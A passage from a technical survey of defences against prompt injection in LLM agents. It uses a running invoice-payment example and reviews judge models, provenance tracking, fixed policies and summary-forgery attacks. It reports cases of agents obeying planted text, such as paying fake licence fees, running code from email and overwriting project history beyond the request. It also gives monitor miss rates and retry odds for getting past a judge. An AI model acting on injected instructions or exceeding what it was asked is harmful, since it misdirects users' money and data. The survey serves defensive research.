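A user may also change the goal after the planner has finished. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. In the Norvik case, the company could add a detail ("Norvik's invoices need a purchase order"), revise one ("make the limit 3,000 euros") or switch to a new task ("stop paying and list the overdue invoices").

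Tack and colleagues measured how well models handle such changes when no attacker is involved. They took problems with known answers and worked backwards to build conversations whose last message always completed the original problem, so they could score the final answer with the original test. After six changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and from 80.0% to 71.0% on writing database queries.

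Another of their tests is more relevant to a planner, which only has to establish what the user wants, not solve the problem. After each turn on the mathematics problems, they asked GPT-5.1 to state the user's current intent, and a separate judge compared its answer with the correct one.

| Change | Correct after one change | Correct after two |
|---|---|---|
| New detail | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Revised detail | 98.0% | 96.0% |
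| New task | 89.0% | 82.0% |

By this measure, a planner that derives the plan again after each message would handle a new limit well but would fairly often misread a change of task. The messages were scripted and the model is not recent, so the figures for a current planner and real users could be quite different. On database queries with changes of task, restating the user's full intent at every turn raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when the model received the whole request at once.

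Keeping the original plan avoids these misreadings but ignores the user's later requests. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* using Progent, a system that derives a policy of permitted tools and argument limits from the user's request. In 60 simulated sessions with two tasks each and no attack, the agent completed the second task in 7 sessions when the policy was fixed at the first request, and in 41 when each request got a new policy.

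### Authorisations that change in a summary

A long conversation can also alter the trusted prompt. When the text nears the model's limit, the agent's software usually compacts it by having a model write a summary, and the agent continues from that summary. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In every one, the software inserted the summary as a message from the user.

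A planner that reads the latest user message will treat a summary placed there as the user's own words. In one of Fei and colleagues' examples, a user asks a banking agent how much they spent in March. A transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker, and Progent refuses the transfer because the question doesn't call for one. A later summary lists the blocked transfer as unfinished work. Progent derives a new policy from the summary, and that policy permits one transfer, to the attacker's account.

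Newer models usually avoid this mistake. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the planted instruction in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details, but they rarely flagged an account number that the attacker had written as plain data.

Fei and colleagues tested the plain-data case in conversations that resemble the altered Norvik payment. The user gives the landlord's account number and asks what a notice contains. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account number. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. A policy derived from the summary permitted the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%). When GPT-5.5 wrote the policy instead, the share was 59%. Policies derived from the user's own messages never permitted the attacker's account.

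They also prove a limit on any check that sees only text, without knowing who wrote which part:

```text
p(legitimate) − p(forged) ≤ TV

p  = the probability that the policy permits the value in the record
TV = the total variation distance between the two kinds of text,
     from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap)
```

If an attacker writes a record exactly as a genuine sender would, the distance between the forged and genuine records is zero, and the check must permit the forged value as often as the genuine one. The Norvik email is an example, because its added line could be genuine. A better model or summary wouldn't help, because the check needs information from outside the text, such as the supplier file.

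Their remedy for summaries is to give the agent and the planner different inputs. The agent reads the summary. The planner receives the user's original messages, which the software handles as follows:

1. When a message arrives from the user, the software attaches a cryptographic tag to it.
2. At compaction, it copies the tagged messages unchanged and records their order.
3. Before the planner runs, a gate checks every tag, the order and whether any message is missing. If a check fails, the agent may not call any tool.

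In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes where a summary replaced the user's message, the attacker succeeded seven times without the gate and never with it. The gate's checks took less than half a millisecond per request. Fei and colleagues ran these tests on replayed sessions and have not yet built the gate into a working product.

CaMeL depends less on the summary because it attaches authority to individual values, not to the request as a whole, but the attacker still succeeded in three of 36 banking episodes after compaction. OpenAI has changed the Codex component that reviews an agent's actions to attribute summaries to the assistant instead of the user. When Fei and colleagues planted a false payment request in the stored summary, the earlier version approved five of 33 calls and the later version approved none.

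The Norvik pipeline can avoid the problem more simply by keeping its trusted prompt in a configuration file and giving the planner that file each time. This protects the 5,000-euro limit and the list of permitted actions. It doesn't establish which account number is correct, because the prompt doesn't contain one. Fei and colleagues found the same weakness in their gate, which still permitted transfers to the attacker in a few episodes where the user's request did not specify the recipient.

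## Using a model to judge whether a record serves the goal

PlanGuard's fixed rules block the change to Norvik's stored account but leave both the genuine payment and the altered one to a judge model.

A judge model's accuracy depends on what it is given besides the user's goal and the proposed action. For example, including the email that led to a proposed payment gives the judge more information about the payment, but also exposes it to any text an attacker put in the email.

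### A judge that reads the conversation

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a judge that reads much of the conversation, including what tools return. It checks whether each instruction helps the user, even if the instruction looks harmless. In one example, a user wants the preparation steps for carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer tells the agent to add a cost breakdown for every dish. This instruction is fairly harmless, but the user didn't ask for a cost breakdown.

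Task Shield works in four steps:

1. A model extracts every actionable instruction from each new message, including implied and nested ones. Instructions from the user go into a list of user tasks.
2. For each instruction from the agent or a tool, and for each proposed tool call, a model gives a score against every user task. An essential step scores 1, a useful intermediate step or reasonable attempt scores between 0 and 1, and anything else scores 0.
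3. Software adds up the scores. A total of 0 means that the instruction or call is misaligned.
4. Task Shield blocks a misaligned tool call and reminds the agent of the user's tasks. If it finds a misaligned instruction in a tool's output, it passes the output on with a warning.

```text
C(e) = c(e, t1) + c(e, t2) + ... + c(e, tn)

e         = the instruction or tool call under review
t1 ... tn = the user's tasks
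c         = the judge's score, from 0 to 1
```

The threshold is lenient because agents need preparatory steps. Checking which meeting rooms are free doesn't book one, but the agent has to do it first. But a score of 0.1 against a single task is enough to pass. A judge might give `change_account` 0.2 because correct bank details help the company pay its suppliers, and the attacker's record would pass.

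Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, in versions from May and July 2024, and used the same model as agent and judge. The Association for Computational Linguistics published their paper in July 2025, but the results still describe models more than two years old. These are the figures for the strongest of three fixed attacks, which presents the planted text as an important message:

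| | GPT-4o, no defence | GPT-4o, Task Shield | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, Task Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 47.69% | 2.07% | 27.19% | 2.23% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.08% | 69.79% | 49.92% | 54.53% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 69.07% | 73.20% | 68.04% | 68.04% |

The judge blocked most attacks without reducing overall utility. It was least effective in banking, the setting closest to Norvik's, where 6.25% of attacks still succeeded with either model. One likely reason is that an attacker's payment looks much like the payments a banking customer asks for.

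Task Shield can catch an altered argument when the user has supplied the right value. If the user asks for an email to Alice and the agent addresses it to Bob, the judge should score the call 0 under Task Shield's prompt. But the Norvik prompt doesn't mention an account. When a task lacks information, the judge is supposed to infer the missing details from the conversation, which in the Norvik pipeline contains the attacker's email. Task Shield's prompt does include a warning that information from tools may not be trustworthy.

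Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is susceptible to adaptive attacks, which they did not test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing defences with near-zero attack success rates on fixed benchmarks have failed once attackers could optimise against them.

### Judges that see the action without the source text

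Google took a stricter approach for the version of Chrome in which its Gemini model browses on the user's behalf. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, announced the User Alignment Critic in December 2025. It is a separate model, built with Gemini, that checks each action after the planning model has proposed it:

1. The planning model reads the web page and proposes an action, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart.
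2. The Critic receives the user's goal and metadata about the action, without any unfiltered web content.
3. If the action serves the goal, the browser carries it out. Otherwise the Critic vetoes it and sends feedback to the planning model.
4. The planning model makes a new plan. After repeated failures, it can return control to the user.

Parker claims that web content can't poison the Critic directly. It may still do so indirectly, because the planning model has read the page and chooses the action that the metadata describes. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes, so it is hard to judge how much of an attacker's wording could reach the Critic through it. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission before a purchase or payment, even if the Critic has approved the action.

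Parker's post and *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) both describe the Critic, but neither gives any measurement of how well it works. Google attacks Chrome's agent with automatically generated malicious sites, and Parker says the attacks' success rates guide engineering changes. So Google probably has relevant figures, though they may cover all of Chrome's defences together.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a similar judge in the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The judge is a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls before a risky action runs. The software removes tool outputs from the classifier's input because planted text usually arrives in them. It also removes the agent's own messages so that they can't bias the classifier toward approval.

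The classifier has two stages. The first is fast, answers yes or no, and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons before answering.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions came from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded what the user had asked for, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

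In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For example, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's history. A judge could make a similar mistake with Norvik by wrongly assuming that the company's permission to pay invoices covers any account an email might name.

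Withholding text can also remove evidence the classifier needs. If the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the identifier came from a genuine query or the agent made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation to make the classifier more resistant to injection. It also found that adding the agent's messages and the tools' output made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Withholding the user's messages too produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

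Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test of the whole system, which includes a separate scan for planted instructions. The testing company Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three current Claude models in this mode. Without extra safeguards, the models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so there was almost nothing left for the classifier to stop. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* cites a researcher's successful attack on one of the same models in August 2026, which was not among the 72 scenarios.

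### Yes-or-no questions inside a fixed policy

In these designs, a deceived judge can let through an action that the user never wanted. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage by giving the judge much less to decide. Before the agent starts work, a planner writes a policy that sets out which tools the agent may call, in what order and with what arguments. Like PlanGuard's planner, it is isolated from outside text. Ordinary software enforces the policy, and the judge answers only questions that code can't settle.

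One of their examples is the request "Summarize notes.md and email it to Alice." In simplified form, the policy looks like this:

```python
read_file(path="notes.md")@notes .
send_email(to="alice@corp.com", body=PREDICATE(is_summary))

def is_summary(body):
    return verify_with_ai(
        "Does this email faithfully summarise the document?",
        email=body, document=notes.result)
```

The dot means "then", and `@notes` saves the result of the first call for later checks. The function `is_summary` is a semantic predicate, which is a condition on an argument, evaluated by a judge model. The judge receives the document and the proposed email, but not the rest of the agent's activity.

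Suppose an attacker has planted text in the notes and controls the agent.

| Proposed call | Fixed policy | Judge's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Email the notes to the attacker | Blocks it | Makes no difference |
| Email Alice before reading the notes | Blocks it | Makes no difference |
| Send Alice a second email | Blocks it | Makes no difference |
| Send Alice a faithful summary | Permits it | Should be yes |
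| Send Alice the attacker's message | Permits it | Should be no |

The judge reads the notes too, so the planted text could deceive it. Alice would then receive a false or malicious message from someone she trusts, which could do real harm. But the attacker couldn't add a recipient or send anything else. The judge can only narrow what the fixed policy permits, so a wrong "yes" has the same effect as leaving the semantic predicate out.

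For their security results, Tiffany and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls the agent completely and the judge always answers "yes". They then worked out whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal, using automated checks and deciding the remaining cases by hand. For comparison, they tested a plain list of permitted tools, also written for each task.

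| Benchmark | Attacks blocked by the tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and the attacks that Tiffany and colleagues wrote for it misuse tools that the task needs. A tool list does little to stop these attacks, and Sapien is also noticeably weaker there.

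These percentages measure the fixed policy alone, because the assumption removes any benefit from the judge. On each benchmark, over 80% of the successful attacks depended on meaning, usually that of text the agent writes, such as an email or a file. Sapien had either left that text unrestricted or assigned it to the judge. A judge that resisted some deception would therefore raise the percentages, but Tiffany and colleagues don't report by how much.

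The policies reduced utility only slightly. On AgentDojo, the agent completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. Some of the failures occurred because the judge interpreted a request too literally. In one case, it rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the bank's data listed the rent as a one-time payment.

The delay was larger. AgentDojo tasks took an average of 66 to 144 seconds with a policy, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without one. Writing the policy accounted for most of the difference. The Norvik pipeline could avoid most of this delay by storing one policy and reusing it for every email.

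If a Sapien policy for Norvik allowed payments only to the account on file and relied on the judge to check the note, an attacker who deceived the judge could falsify the note but couldn't redirect the money. However, the planner might omit the account rule. In some of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the policy restricted which payment the agent could edit but didn't restrict the new recipient.

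### What a judge can learn about account 9026

All of these judges have the same difficulty with the altered payment. The table compares what a judge could learn by reading each source in addition to the trusted prompt and the record.

| Additional source | What it reveals about account 9026 | How an attacker can influence the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Through values in the record |
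| The extractor's reasoning | Whatever the extractor wrote about it | By misleading the extractor |
| The email | That the sender announced a change | Directly |
| The supplier file | That it differs from the account on file | Through values in the record |

A judge given only "pay Norvik 4,200 euros to the account ending in 9026" can't detect that the account is new. It will probably approve the payment, since the company asked the pipeline to pay invoices.

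Reading the email gives the judge a clue, because a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of fraud. But the attacker can add a false explanation that the judge can't verify, or remove the clue by not announcing the change.

Some designs fall between these extremes, such as *Agent-Sentry* (2026), whose judge receives each argument's origin and a short, marked excerpt of the untrusted text.

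*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decisions should depend only on the parts of untrusted data relevant to the task. The line about account 9026 is relevant to paying the invoice, so this principle wouldn't clearly exclude it.

With the supplier file, the judge can learn that the account is new without seeing the attacker's text. Anthropic made a comparable change to Claude Code's classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases. It gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of Apollo's attacks that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%.

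Once the supplier file is available, though, a program can compare two account numbers more reliably than a judge can. A judge is more useful for questions that exact matching can't settle, such as whether "Norvik Ltd" and "Norvik Trading" are the same supplier, or whether a note describes a delivery or gives the executor an instruction. The judge has to read the note to answer the second question, so it is still somewhat exposed to any instructions the note contains.

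### Stopping the record before it runs

The executor has to wait for the judge's verdict. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reported in October 2026 that researchers at the security company Salt Labs got the AI agent Manus to run code from an email, and that Manus warned the user only after the code had run. Salt Labs says the attack no longer works.

The executor must wait for the judge's verdict before making the Norvik payment, because a late warning would leave the company trying to recover 4,200 euros from a stranger's account. Sapien's questions to its judge added 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to an average AgentDojo task, a negligible delay for an invoice due at the end of the month. The executor must also act on exactly the record that the judge approved. If another model rewrites the note or fills in a missing value afterwards, the executor will act on something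 the judge didn't approve.

After a veto, Chrome and Claude Code both let the agent try again, which rescues legitimate tasks from false alarms but also gives an attacker more attempts. If m is the chance that the judge misses a harmful action, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is:

```text
1 − (1 − m)^k
```

At the 5.7% miss rate that Anthropic measured for simulated data theft, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets past the judge is about 16%. The true figure is probably lower, because real attempts resemble one another and a judge that blocks the first will often block the rest. Claude Code limits the number of attempts by stopping the agent after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

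Rerunning the extractor on the same email is unlikely to produce a better record, so the Norvik pipeline can send a rejected record straight to a clerk. The clerk will be more reliable if few records arrive this way. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among routine approval requests in a coding session. Only 13.6% rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Their rejection rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

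## When the trusted prompt leaves the decision to the text

Suppose the company shortens its prompt to "Handle the requests in this inbox." As with other vague prompts, a reference plan derived from it could permit almost anything a supplier might ask for. A judge model has a similar problem, because almost any action an email requests serves the goal of handling requests.

With this prompt, the company delegates some of its authority to whoever writes to the inbox, without saying how much. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* allows for delegation in its definition of a legitimate action. Every action must trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user, but when that user tells an agent to follow outside content, such as a recipe, its steps are authorised "within the delegated scope". An inbox lacks the obvious scope of a recipe, so a check needs rules for who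 may request which action and which source each value must come from.

Prompts that delegate this much are common in benchmarks. A typical AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file called payments.txt and pay the bill, which leaves the recipient, the amount and the reference to whoever wrote the file. *Agent-Sentry*, which presents a defence that tracks where values come from, considers this unrealistic and expects a real user to supply at least one sensitive detail, such as the recipient's account number. That may be true of a person typing a request, but a company writes a pipeline's prompt before the invoices arrive, so the prompt can't contain their details.

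### Tracing each argument to its source

Knowing that a task record draws on an email says little, since every record in the Norvik pipeline does. Agent-Sentry records the provenance of each argument separately. For every value in a tool call, it notes which earlier tool call or prompt supplied the value, and whether the agent copied it, derived it or made it up. If the agent looks up the account for a genuine payment in the supplier file, the two Norvik payments differ in one row:

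| Argument | Genuine payment | Altered payment |
|---|---|---|
| supplier | Norvik, from the email | Norvik, from the email |
| amount | 4200.00, from the email | 4200.00, from the email |
| account | 4417, from the supplier file | 9026, from the email |

A program can detect this difference without understanding the email. But if 4417 appears on Norvik's invoice and the agent copies it from there, the sources are identical and only the values differ.

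The agent reports the sources itself, in extra fields that the software removes before the tool runs. This is a weakness, because the agent has already read the attacker's text. The software therefore checks that any value the agent says it copied appears in the source it named, and also searches the untrusted text for that value. A forged sender field inside an email doesn't make the email trusted, because Agent-Sentry assigns trust to whole tools and treats the mail reader as untrusted. For the same reason, it gives Norvik's emails the same label as a stranger's.

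When the agent proposes an action with outside effects, up to three layers examine it in order.

1. A classifier looks at the pattern of tool calls and sources, but not at the meaning of any text. One version computes 17 features, such as the share of arguments that come from untrusted tools, and estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action below 0.33, blocks it from 0.66 upwards and passes on anything in between.
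2. An allowlist holds the values that each tool received in earlier legitimate runs. It covers arguments that change slowly, such as recipients and accounts, but not amounts or free text. The layer allows known values from trusted sources and passes on the rest.
3. A judge model makes the final decision.

The allowlist checks the source as well as the value because the same value can be right in one task and wrong in another. In the workspace tests, lily.white@gmail.com is a proper recipient when the user asks to email Lily. In another run, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but planted text tells the agent to email her. A plain list of permitted addresses would either allow both emails or block both. In the second run, Agent-Sentry detects that the address came from untrusted text and refers the call to the judge, which finds no request from the user to email anyone.

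The judge receives five inputs:

- the user's prompt
- the proposed tool call
- the source of each argument
- a few of the preceding tool calls
- a short excerpt from each untrusted text that supplied a value.

For each argument, the judge decides whether the value came from the ordinary content of its source or from an embedded command or claim of authority. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the bill in bills.txt, and the file contains an account number the agent has never used. The judge should allow the payment if the number is part of the bill, but block it if the number comes from a line at the end saying "use this account instead".

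This test would probably catch the line about Norvik's new account, because the line reads like an instruction to the company's accounts department. It would also block a genuine announcement with the same wording. The developers accept that it won't reliably catch a fake invoice that looks like the real one and has the attacker's account in the usual place.

Another problem is that the judge is prompted to treat any command in an excerpt as a sign of attack, even when the excerpt comes from an inbox full of requests. "Please pay 4,200 euros by 30 October" is a command, and the company wants the pipeline to act on it. The judge might accept it after reading the user's prompt, but the distinction between content and command is much less useful when the content consists of requests.

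### How well Agent-Sentry handles delegated prompts

*Agent-Sentry* tests its system by replaying recorded runs of seven agents. The paper's own benchmark has 3,299 legitimate runs and 2,081 successful attacks, and most of its prompts name at least one sensitive value. The paper also uses the original tasks from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which leave those values to outside text. Some tests replace the learned classifier with rules built from eleven hand-written detectors.

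| Test runs | First layer | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own benchmark | Classifier, tested on unseen runs | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Original tasks | Classifier, fitted to the own benchmark | 64.4% | 90.9% |
| Original tasks | Rules, fitted to the own benchmark | 79.1% | 95.0% |
| Original tasks | Rules, fitted to other runs of the original tasks | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Original tasks | Rules, fitted to the test runs themselves | 95.1% | 94.3% |

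The figures in the paper's abstract come from the last row, where the rules had been developed using every run in the test. The developers argue that competing systems have comparable information, since their written policies also cover the whole benchmark. The rows above the last one are a better guide for a company that receives new emails every day.

With the classifier from the first row, Agent-Sentry blocked more than a third of the legitimate runs on the original tasks. The developers attribute this partly to the delegated prompts, because a value the user wanted from a file looks the same as one an attacker planted there. The Norvik prompt is also delegated, so a company would need to fit the system to its own traffic.

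An attacker can't defeat Agent-Sentry's first two layers by rewording the attack. The system blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of attacks across three styles of planted instruction. On the developers' own benchmark, the judge decided only 3.1% of actions. When it decided every action alone, it allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, close to the results for the whole system. With an untuned prompt, those figures fell to 82.0% and 75.5%, so the first two layers mainly make the system less dependent on one well-chosen prompt.

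### Acting on a value from an untrusted source

A system that knows a value came from outside still has to decide whether to use it. Forbidding all such values would stop the Norvik pipeline, since the amount on an invoice has to come from the supplier.

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows outside text to supply some values but not to choose the target of an action. The trusted material is the user's request, the company's policy and the tool definitions. An action is admissible if the trusted material authorises what it does and to whom, while its other arguments may come from trusted material or outside text. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, and the invoice contains a line redirecting the payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

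PROVISO doesn't enforce this as a rule. A small neural network with 17.4 million trainable parameters learns from the outcomes of past cases:

1. Software splits the case into segments and labels each as trusted, external, part of the proposed action or part of an alternative. The alternative can be a refusal or a different way to complete the task.
2. The network compares the segments twice, so that it can notice a mismatch between two accounts and then look for where the odd one came from.
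3. It estimates the value of each action and chooses the one with the higher score:

```text
score(a) = V(a) − t(a)

V(a) = the estimated chance that action a is both safe and useful
t(a) = an offset that sets how readily the system departs
       from the proposed action
```

Comparing two actions means including the harm of refusing, which leaves a legitimate invoice unpaid. On AgentDojo, PROVISO completed 87.63% of tasks when there was no attack and reduced attack success to 0.28%. SecAlign, which trains the model itself to resist planted instructions, completed 88.66% but let 3.46% of attacks succeed.

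These figures are good but are weak evidence for using provenance. In the AgentDojo test, the network received the outside text inside the two candidate runs, not as separate segments labelled external. PROVISO also ran both candidates in a copy of the environment before choosing one, which a company can't do with a bank transfer. Yan and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark and didn't test attacks designed to defeat PROVISO.

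A stricter approach requires confirmation from a source the attacker doesn't control. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, propose evidence-carrying agents, which read screenshots and web pages as well as text. They note that an agent can do harm without obeying a planted command if it acts on a false claim, such as that a page belongs to a real bank.

In their design, each tool has a list of conditions that must hold before it runs. For sending an email, the recipient must be trusted, the user must have intended the content, and the attachments must be permitted. The agent's own statements don't count as evidence. Separate programs examine the page's code, its visible text and its accessibility data, and issue certificates for the facts they can confirm. Each certificate names its source and carries a trust label. A fixed program, the gate, then decides:

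- It allows the action if acceptable certificates cover every condition.
- It asks a person if evidence is missing but the action is reversible.
- It blocks the action if evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

For the altered Norvik payment, a text reader could certify that the email contains "9026", with a label marking the email as untrusted. That certificate confirms what the email contains, not who owns the account. A payment tool that requires an account from the supplier file would block the record. If whoever wrote the conditions forgot that one, the payment would pass. Zhang, Zheng and Yang express this dependence as a bound:

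```text
P(wrongly allowed) ≤ s + i + (e1 + e2 + ... + en)

s        = the chance that the list omits a necessary condition
i        = the chance that an action bypasses the gate
e1 ... en = the chance of a false certificate for each condition
            that lacks support
```

In 200 constructed tasks, none of the 140 unsafe actions ran, and the agents completed all the legitimate tasks. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be as high as 2.67%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. When the gate used only one of the certifying programs, 40% of the attacks based on a false belief got through. The programs can also fail, and in a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks on the structure of a page or its metadata succeeded. The paper doesn't claim that the current parser is ready for production.

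Listing the conditions may be the hardest part. On its first attempt, GPT-5.4 found only 46% of the necessary conditions for 12 new tools, by a strict count. Testing and an expert's review raised this to 100%, and the expert spent less than a minute on each tool. Norvik's pipeline has few tools, so an employee could write the conditions by hand.

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) fixes the plan and then controls the data, as CaMeL does, but extends the protection across several requests. For example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice from a supplier called Acme and remember its details. On Tuesday, the user says "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". If an attacker wrote the account number on the invoice, that number stays in the agent's memory overnight and could misdirect Tuesday's payment.

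SPA's planner writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. It sees descriptions of the stored results, such as "details of the Acme invoice", but not the results themselves. A program then labels every value in the plan for confidentiality and for integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. A result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input, even if a model has summarised or rewritten it. The plan may run only if every tool call satisfies two conditions:

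```text
integrity of the inputs        ≥ the level the tool requires
confidentiality of the inputs  ≤ the level the tool may receive
```

The untrusted label also covers decisions. If an email determines whether a payment is made, the payment counts as untrusted even when every value in it comes from the supplier file. The precaution is sound, but it prevents most of the work an invoice pipeline is meant to do.

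| Test | Labels | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| Single requests | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several linked requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several linked requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Of the 949 attacks in the single-request tests, the labels stopped four that would otherwise have succeeded. With the labels, the agent also failed nearly half of the tasks it could complete without them. These results understate the labels' value because the attack relied mainly on planted instructions, which a fixed plan already resists. All four stopped attacks were in banking, where a wrong argument matters most. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that they have not yet tested attacks designed to plant a value for a later request.

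They suggest recovering some of the lost tasks by setting a separate requirement for each argument, or by raising a value's integrity after an explicit check. For Norvik, the payment tool could accept the amount from the email but require the account to come from the supplier file. The tool would also have to allow payments prompted by an email.

### When text changes a judgement but not an action

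Controlling an action's arguments doesn't protect every delegated decision. If an inbox contains thirty requests, a model may also decide which are urgent, which are complaints and which it can ignore. An attacker can influence those choices without adding an action or changing an argument.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* treats this as one of four conditions that an agent must meet together:

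| Condition | Requirement | A violation in the Norvik pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | A tool does only what it declares | The payment tool also copies the supplier file |
| Instruction integrity | Actions trace back to the user or to what the user delegated | An email makes the agent delete a supplier |
| Data flow integrity | Values respect rules about their source and destination | An account from the email reaches the payment tool |
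| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | Praise for a supplier moves its invoice to the front |

The third row is a violation only if someone has made a rule that accounts must come from the supplier file. The paper's examples of this condition mostly concern secrets leaving the system, so someone could easily write rules that cover those cases but not the altered payment.

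The paper's example of a biased judgement is an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submission claims that leading experts consider it the best work in its field. The agent doesn't mistake this claim for an instruction and makes no unauthorised tool call, but it writes a more favourable review. The condition that this violates is:

```text
J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

J = the agent's decision
q = the user's request
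d = the outside text, such as the submitted paper
δ = added text that doesn't change the correct answer
```

A plan fixed in advance does not help here, because the plan calls for a review and the agent produces one. Isolating the text isn't possible either, since a reviewer has to read the submission. The paper credits CaMeL with full protection for instructions and data flow but none for judgement, and finds that no existing system provides all four conditions.

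The formula is also hard to apply because someone has to know which text is irrelevant. "Final notice before legal action" should probably move an invoice to the front only if it is true, and the company can't tell that from the email. The company can reduce the influence of an email's wording by basing the order of payment on the terms agreed with each supplier.

### What a trusted reference changes

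A July 2026 test by the security company Zscaler shows how much such a decision can depend on an independent reference. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two groups of malicious websites. One site imitated DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the page called it the "verified, authoritative destination" for DeBank and told models to rank it first.

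Zscaler asked an agent, running on 26 different models in turn, to identify the trusted DeBank addresses:

| What the agent received | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | None |
| The fake site and other sources, without the official one | GPT-5.4 |
| The fake site alone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The agent's only task was to judge, so no tool call went wrong here. The two models failed under different conditions, and Zscaler doesn't say how often it repeated each test, so the result can't be used to rank models. The effect of the official site is more informative, because it removed every error. For Norvik, the supplier file can serve the same purpose.

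In the other campaign, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a licence key for three dollars. Four of the 26 models paid: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. Zscaler had given the agent a payment tool with no spending limit, but a limit might not have helped. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media he suspected the attackers had kept the amounts low to stay within agents' usual spending limits. Attackers could also keep each invoice below a 5,000-euro limit, so a company should also limit the total paid to each supplier per month.

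It is unclear whether the scam has earned anything from agents. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an incident entry dated 3 July, lists financial losses. Zscaler found that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but these were larger than the site requested, and Zscaler suggests they may come from earlier attacks.

### Resolving the Norvik case

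The company can keep its broad prompt if it states separately what the people who write to the inbox may ask for. For this pipeline, the delegation could look like this:

| Request | Who may make it | What the email may supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an invoice | A supplier on file | Amount, due date | Account |
| Change bank details | A supplier on file, but only a clerk may carry it out | The fact that a change was requested | New account |
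| Change a phone number or email address | As above | As above | New contact details |
| Anything else | Anyone | A message for a clerk | Any decision to act |

Contact details need the same protection as bank details because the company uses them to confirm changes. If an email could change the phone number on file for Norvik, an attacker could substitute their own number and receive the clerk's next confirmation call.

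Three checks then enforce the first two rows: a sender rule, a lookup in the supplier file and confirmation by a person. Ordinary code can run the first two:

```python
supplier = supplier_file.find_by_address(verified_sender)

if supplier is None:
    send_to_clerk(email)
elif record.action != "pay_invoice" or record.amount >= 5000:
    send_to_clerk(email)
elif record.account_in_email not in (None, supplier.account):
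    hold_payment(record)
    ask_clerk_to_phone(supplier.phone)
else:
    pay(supplier.id, record.amount, supplier.account)
```

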